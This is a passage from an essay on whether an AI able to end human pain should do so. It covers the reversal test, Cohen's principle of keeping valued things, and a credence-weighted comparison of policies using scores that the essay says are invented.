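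SFFaudio's reviewer of the audiobook of Card's *The Worthing Saga* finds its main theme in a remark by the character Stipock, that people who try to eliminate pain from their lives also destroy all hope of pleasure. The reviewer compares the book to C. S. Lewis's *The Problem of Pain* and thinks Card takes his characters from a safe innocence into terrible pain and "genuine joy". This is the contrast claim again, and Card's first chapter is a little awkward for it, because the grandmother joked with her guest on her last evening about who might warm his bed.

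Sala's brother, Lared, is better evidence of a gain. Until that night he had thought about the future without imagining drought or snow, and now he dreads the winter. Perhaps he has begun to think ahead, which is an important part of running one's own life. But somebody could have taught him that by putting him in charge of the firewood. The depth also goes partly to the wrong people. Elmo's wife was hurt, while the protectors and Card's readers get a world with stories in it.

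The protectors do further harm by stopping suddenly. The villagers have no practice controlling their tempers or handling hot gruel, so they hurt themselves and each other more than people who had always lived with pain would. An AI that had protected people for generations could not restore the old world just by withdrawing, so it has a reason to think carefully before making people dependent on it, and to withdraw slowly, if at all.

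### The reversal test

People often favour the state of things they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose between six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, about 60% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, about 58% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

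Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. They would ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to decrease it, and vice versa. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present amount is better than any nearby amount. Few amounts can be the best, so without an explanation it is reasonable to suspect bias. Their main example is intelligence, but they say the test also applies to emotional well-being.

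Suppose a man thinks life would be shallower if bereaved people grieved half as painfully. The test asks him whether life would be deeper if they grieved twice as painfully. If he wouldn't add grief, he has to say why the present amount is right. Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of answer:

- **Evolution might have found the best amount.** But natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and they had no doctors. It was not aiming at good lives.
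- **The change might cost too much.** People would have to rethink funerals, for instance. But a cost that people pay once has to be large to outweigh a benefit that lasts.
- **The change might be risky.** This is a good reason only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, and surprises can be pleasant too.
- **People might change so much that they were no longer the same people.** This is more plausible for a large change than a small one. Bostrom and Ord point out that children also change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

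He could also say that people ought to grieve more than they do. That would pass the test, because he would no longer be defending the present amount of grief.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test, which we can apply to grief with an invented example. A virus spreads that makes bereavement hurt twice as much. Doctors can't cure it, but they develop a permanent treatment that halves the pain, so people feel what they felt before. Years later the virus dies out. Unless someone releases it again, grief will hurt half as much as it did before the virus. Hardly anyone would want to release it, even though that would keep the pain at its original level. That suggests it would be good to halve the pain of grief today.

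The argument is strong for halving grief but weaker for abolishing it. Bostrom and Ord say that their test usually gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. Repeating the virus story would halve grief each time, and the regress argument similarly lowers the cap on pain step by step. But people could answer differently once grief had become faint, and some might well want the virus back if widows were beginning to forget their husbands.

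The test also requires a quantity that can go up or down, but "the amount of suffering" combines famine with remorse, and someone can want much less famine and the same amount of remorse. The test should therefore treat each kind of suffering separately. A defender of famine will then find it much harder to answer than a defender of remorse will. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed one way of answering it.

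### Reasons to keep what people already love

Preferring what already exists isn't always a bias. Nebel defends some of these preferences with a principle from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist now, even if we could replace them with something equally good or better. A mother would not exchange her son for a slightly kinder boy, and we can explain her refusal without showing that he is the best possible child.

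Many things people value developed around loss, such as requiems, wedding vows that mention death, and friendships that began at a funeral. If ending grief would make these things meaningless to the people who love them, Cohen's principle gives some reason not to end it, even if something equally good would replace them. Nebel calls this only a partial answer to the reversal test, because other reasons can outweigh it. He also notes that the status quo sometimes preserves injustice or harm. The principle gives no reason to keep those, so it can support preserving requiems without supporting the diseases that people die of.

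Cohen's principle also favors whatever people already value at the time. Children who grew up without grief would love other music and make other vows, and the principle would then count against bringing grief back. So it can't show that a world with grief is better. But if people have built their lives around grief and want to keep it, the principle does give an AI a reason to offer them a life without it rather than impose one.

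### A calculation with four views

If an AI can't tell which view is right, it can give each one a *credence*, or probability of being true, and see which policy does best on average. Three possible policies are to end agony for everyone and leave all other pain, to end all pain for everyone, or to end agony for everyone and offer to remove other pain from anyone who wants this.

The scores below are invented. For each view, 0 means leaving the world as it is, and 100 means the best result possible according to that view.

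| | End agony | End all pain | End agony, offer the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value depends on exposure to loss | 90 | -60 | 40 |
| Path of courage | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| End all suffering | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Chosen difficulty is enough | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Ending all pain scores -60 on the first view because people would no longer suffer when they lost someone they loved. The offer scores 90 on the third view because Pearce mainly objects to involuntary suffering, and few people would suffer against their will if they could have their suffering removed.

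If the AI gives each of the four views a credence of 25%, ending agony scores 75 on average, since (90 + 100 + 50 + 60) / 4 = 75. The next table shows the averages for this case and for four others, in which the AI gives one view 55% and the other three 15% each.

| Credences | End agony | End all pain | End agony, offer the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 75 | 25 | 77.5 |
| 55% exposure to loss | 81 | -9 | 62.5 |
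| 55% path of courage | 85 | 23 | 78.5 |
| 55% end all suffering | 65 | 55 | 82.5 |
| 55% chosen difficulty | 69 | 31 | 86.5 |

Ending agony beats leaving the world alone whatever the AI's credences, because all four views give it a positive score. Ending everyone's pain without asking does worst in every row. To prefer it to the offer, the AI would need a credence above 88% in Pearce's view, if it divided the rest equally among the other three. An AI that leaned towards either of the first two views would end agony without making the offer, while one that leaned towards either of the other two would do both.

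The calculation also assumes that 100 points are worth the same on every view. An abolitionist may think far more is at stake than a defender of chosen difficulty does. If we multiply the abolitionist's scores by ten and keep equal credences, the offer still wins, with 280 points against 250 for ending all pain. Ending all pain comes out ahead only if we multiply them by more than 22. If we multiply the first view's scores by ten instead, ending agony alone wins easily.

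### What an offer changes

The most questionable number in the table is the first view's score of 40 for the offer. If someone who holds that view thinks offering to remove grief is as bad as removing it, the score becomes -60. With equal credence in each view, the offer's average then falls from 77.5 to 52.5, well below the average for ending agony alone.

An offer to end pain affects even the people who refuse it. If a widow could stop hurting within hours, her employer might expect her back on Monday, and her children might get impatient with her for crying. But people already live with offers like this. Many women can have an epidural during labour, and some decline it. Other people sometimes press them to decide one way or the other, which does harm, but hardly anyone concludes that nobody should have epidurals. The AI could reduce the pressure by keeping each person's decision private.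 So the offer probably deserves a score closer to 40 than to -60.

Children and animals can't accept an offer of pain relief, and it seems wrong to make a baby with earache wait eighteen years until she can. The AI could leave pain off by default and let her switch it on later, as one reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested, but she would then have to choose whether to feel pain without ever having felt it.

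### Changes that people might not want to undo

Even if an AI could restore pain at any time, people who had lost it might never ask for it back. Their contentment would be weak evidence that the change was good. In an example of Dorsey's that Nebel discusses, Erin trains for years as a dancer, fails, and becomes a painter. To avoid regret, she changes her preferences until she would rather be a great painter than a great dancer. Dorsey doesn't think her new preference shows that painting is better for her. People without grief might likewise prefer their lives because they have adapted to them, and so might people who have always had grief and have learned to value it.

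Nebel suggests looking at what a preference is for, as well as how the person came to have it. In Amartya Sen's example, a housewife has come to accept being dominated. Nebel thinks her preference is irrational because she has strong reasons to reject domination, whether or not she feels them. If we apply this to pain, someone who says "I don't want to stop missing my husband" has at least named something worth wanting, while someone who says "I have got used to agony" has given no reason to keep it.

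An AI could also design the offer to let people compare both states. The removal of pain might lapse after a year, and the person would have to spend a month with ordinary feelings before renewing it. If most people asked for their grief back while they were free of it, that would be good evidence that they had lost something. Good evidence that they hadn't would be nearly everyone renewing and giving sensible reasons both with and without pain. If people always preferred whichever state they were in, the AI would have learned little, but it would not have forced anyone into either state. This design only works for people who have already lived with pain, so it doesn't solve the problem of children.

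Caution also does irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year. If one in a hundred of them dies in agony, a ten-year delay means 6 million such deaths. All four views agree about agony, so the AI has little to learn by waiting. It has more reason to wait before changing something like remorse, where being wrong would matter and a few years' delay would do much less harm.

### Stakes when everyone knows that help is available

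Soares wants people to face real consequences, but in his future everyone would know that an AI could step in. Suppose a woman opens a restaurant, and the AI tells her that it won't rescue the business if customers stay away. If the AI keeps its word, and she believes that it will, her stakes are as real as they would be if the AI didn't exist.

She will probably believe it, because a kind AI could let a restaurant close. She would find it much harder to believe that a kind AI would let her son die of leukaemia to give her decisions more weight. If it did, she would blame the AI rather than bad luck, as she would blame a doctor who withheld a cure. Declining to help can therefore create real stakes when the loss is bearable and the person has accepted the risk, but when the loss is great and unchosen, it would be closer to a threat.

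A superintelligence would do better to leave the difficulty of the restaurant owner's goals as it is and let her choose what to attempt. One reader of *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* proposes instead that the AI act like a game developer, working out how much difficulty each person wants and adjusting the world so that they could reach any goal with a satisfying amount of effort. Nobody could then fail by trying hard at the wrong thing, and the owner might feel like a boy who finds out that his father has been letting him win at chess.

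Another reader separates problems that people want solved from problems that they want to work on. Cancer research is satisfying work, he says, but "no sane person" would refuse to push a button that ended cancer. He suspects that working on a problem is more absorbing when a lot depends on the answer, and he wonders whether simulating the search for a cure could replace real research. Simulations would probably not satisfy anyone who, like Suits's utopians, wants to be needed.

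Some stakes would remain even if the AI never refused anyone anything. It could help a man write to the wife who left him, but it couldn't make her freely choose to come back, and parents would still have only one year in which their daughter is five.
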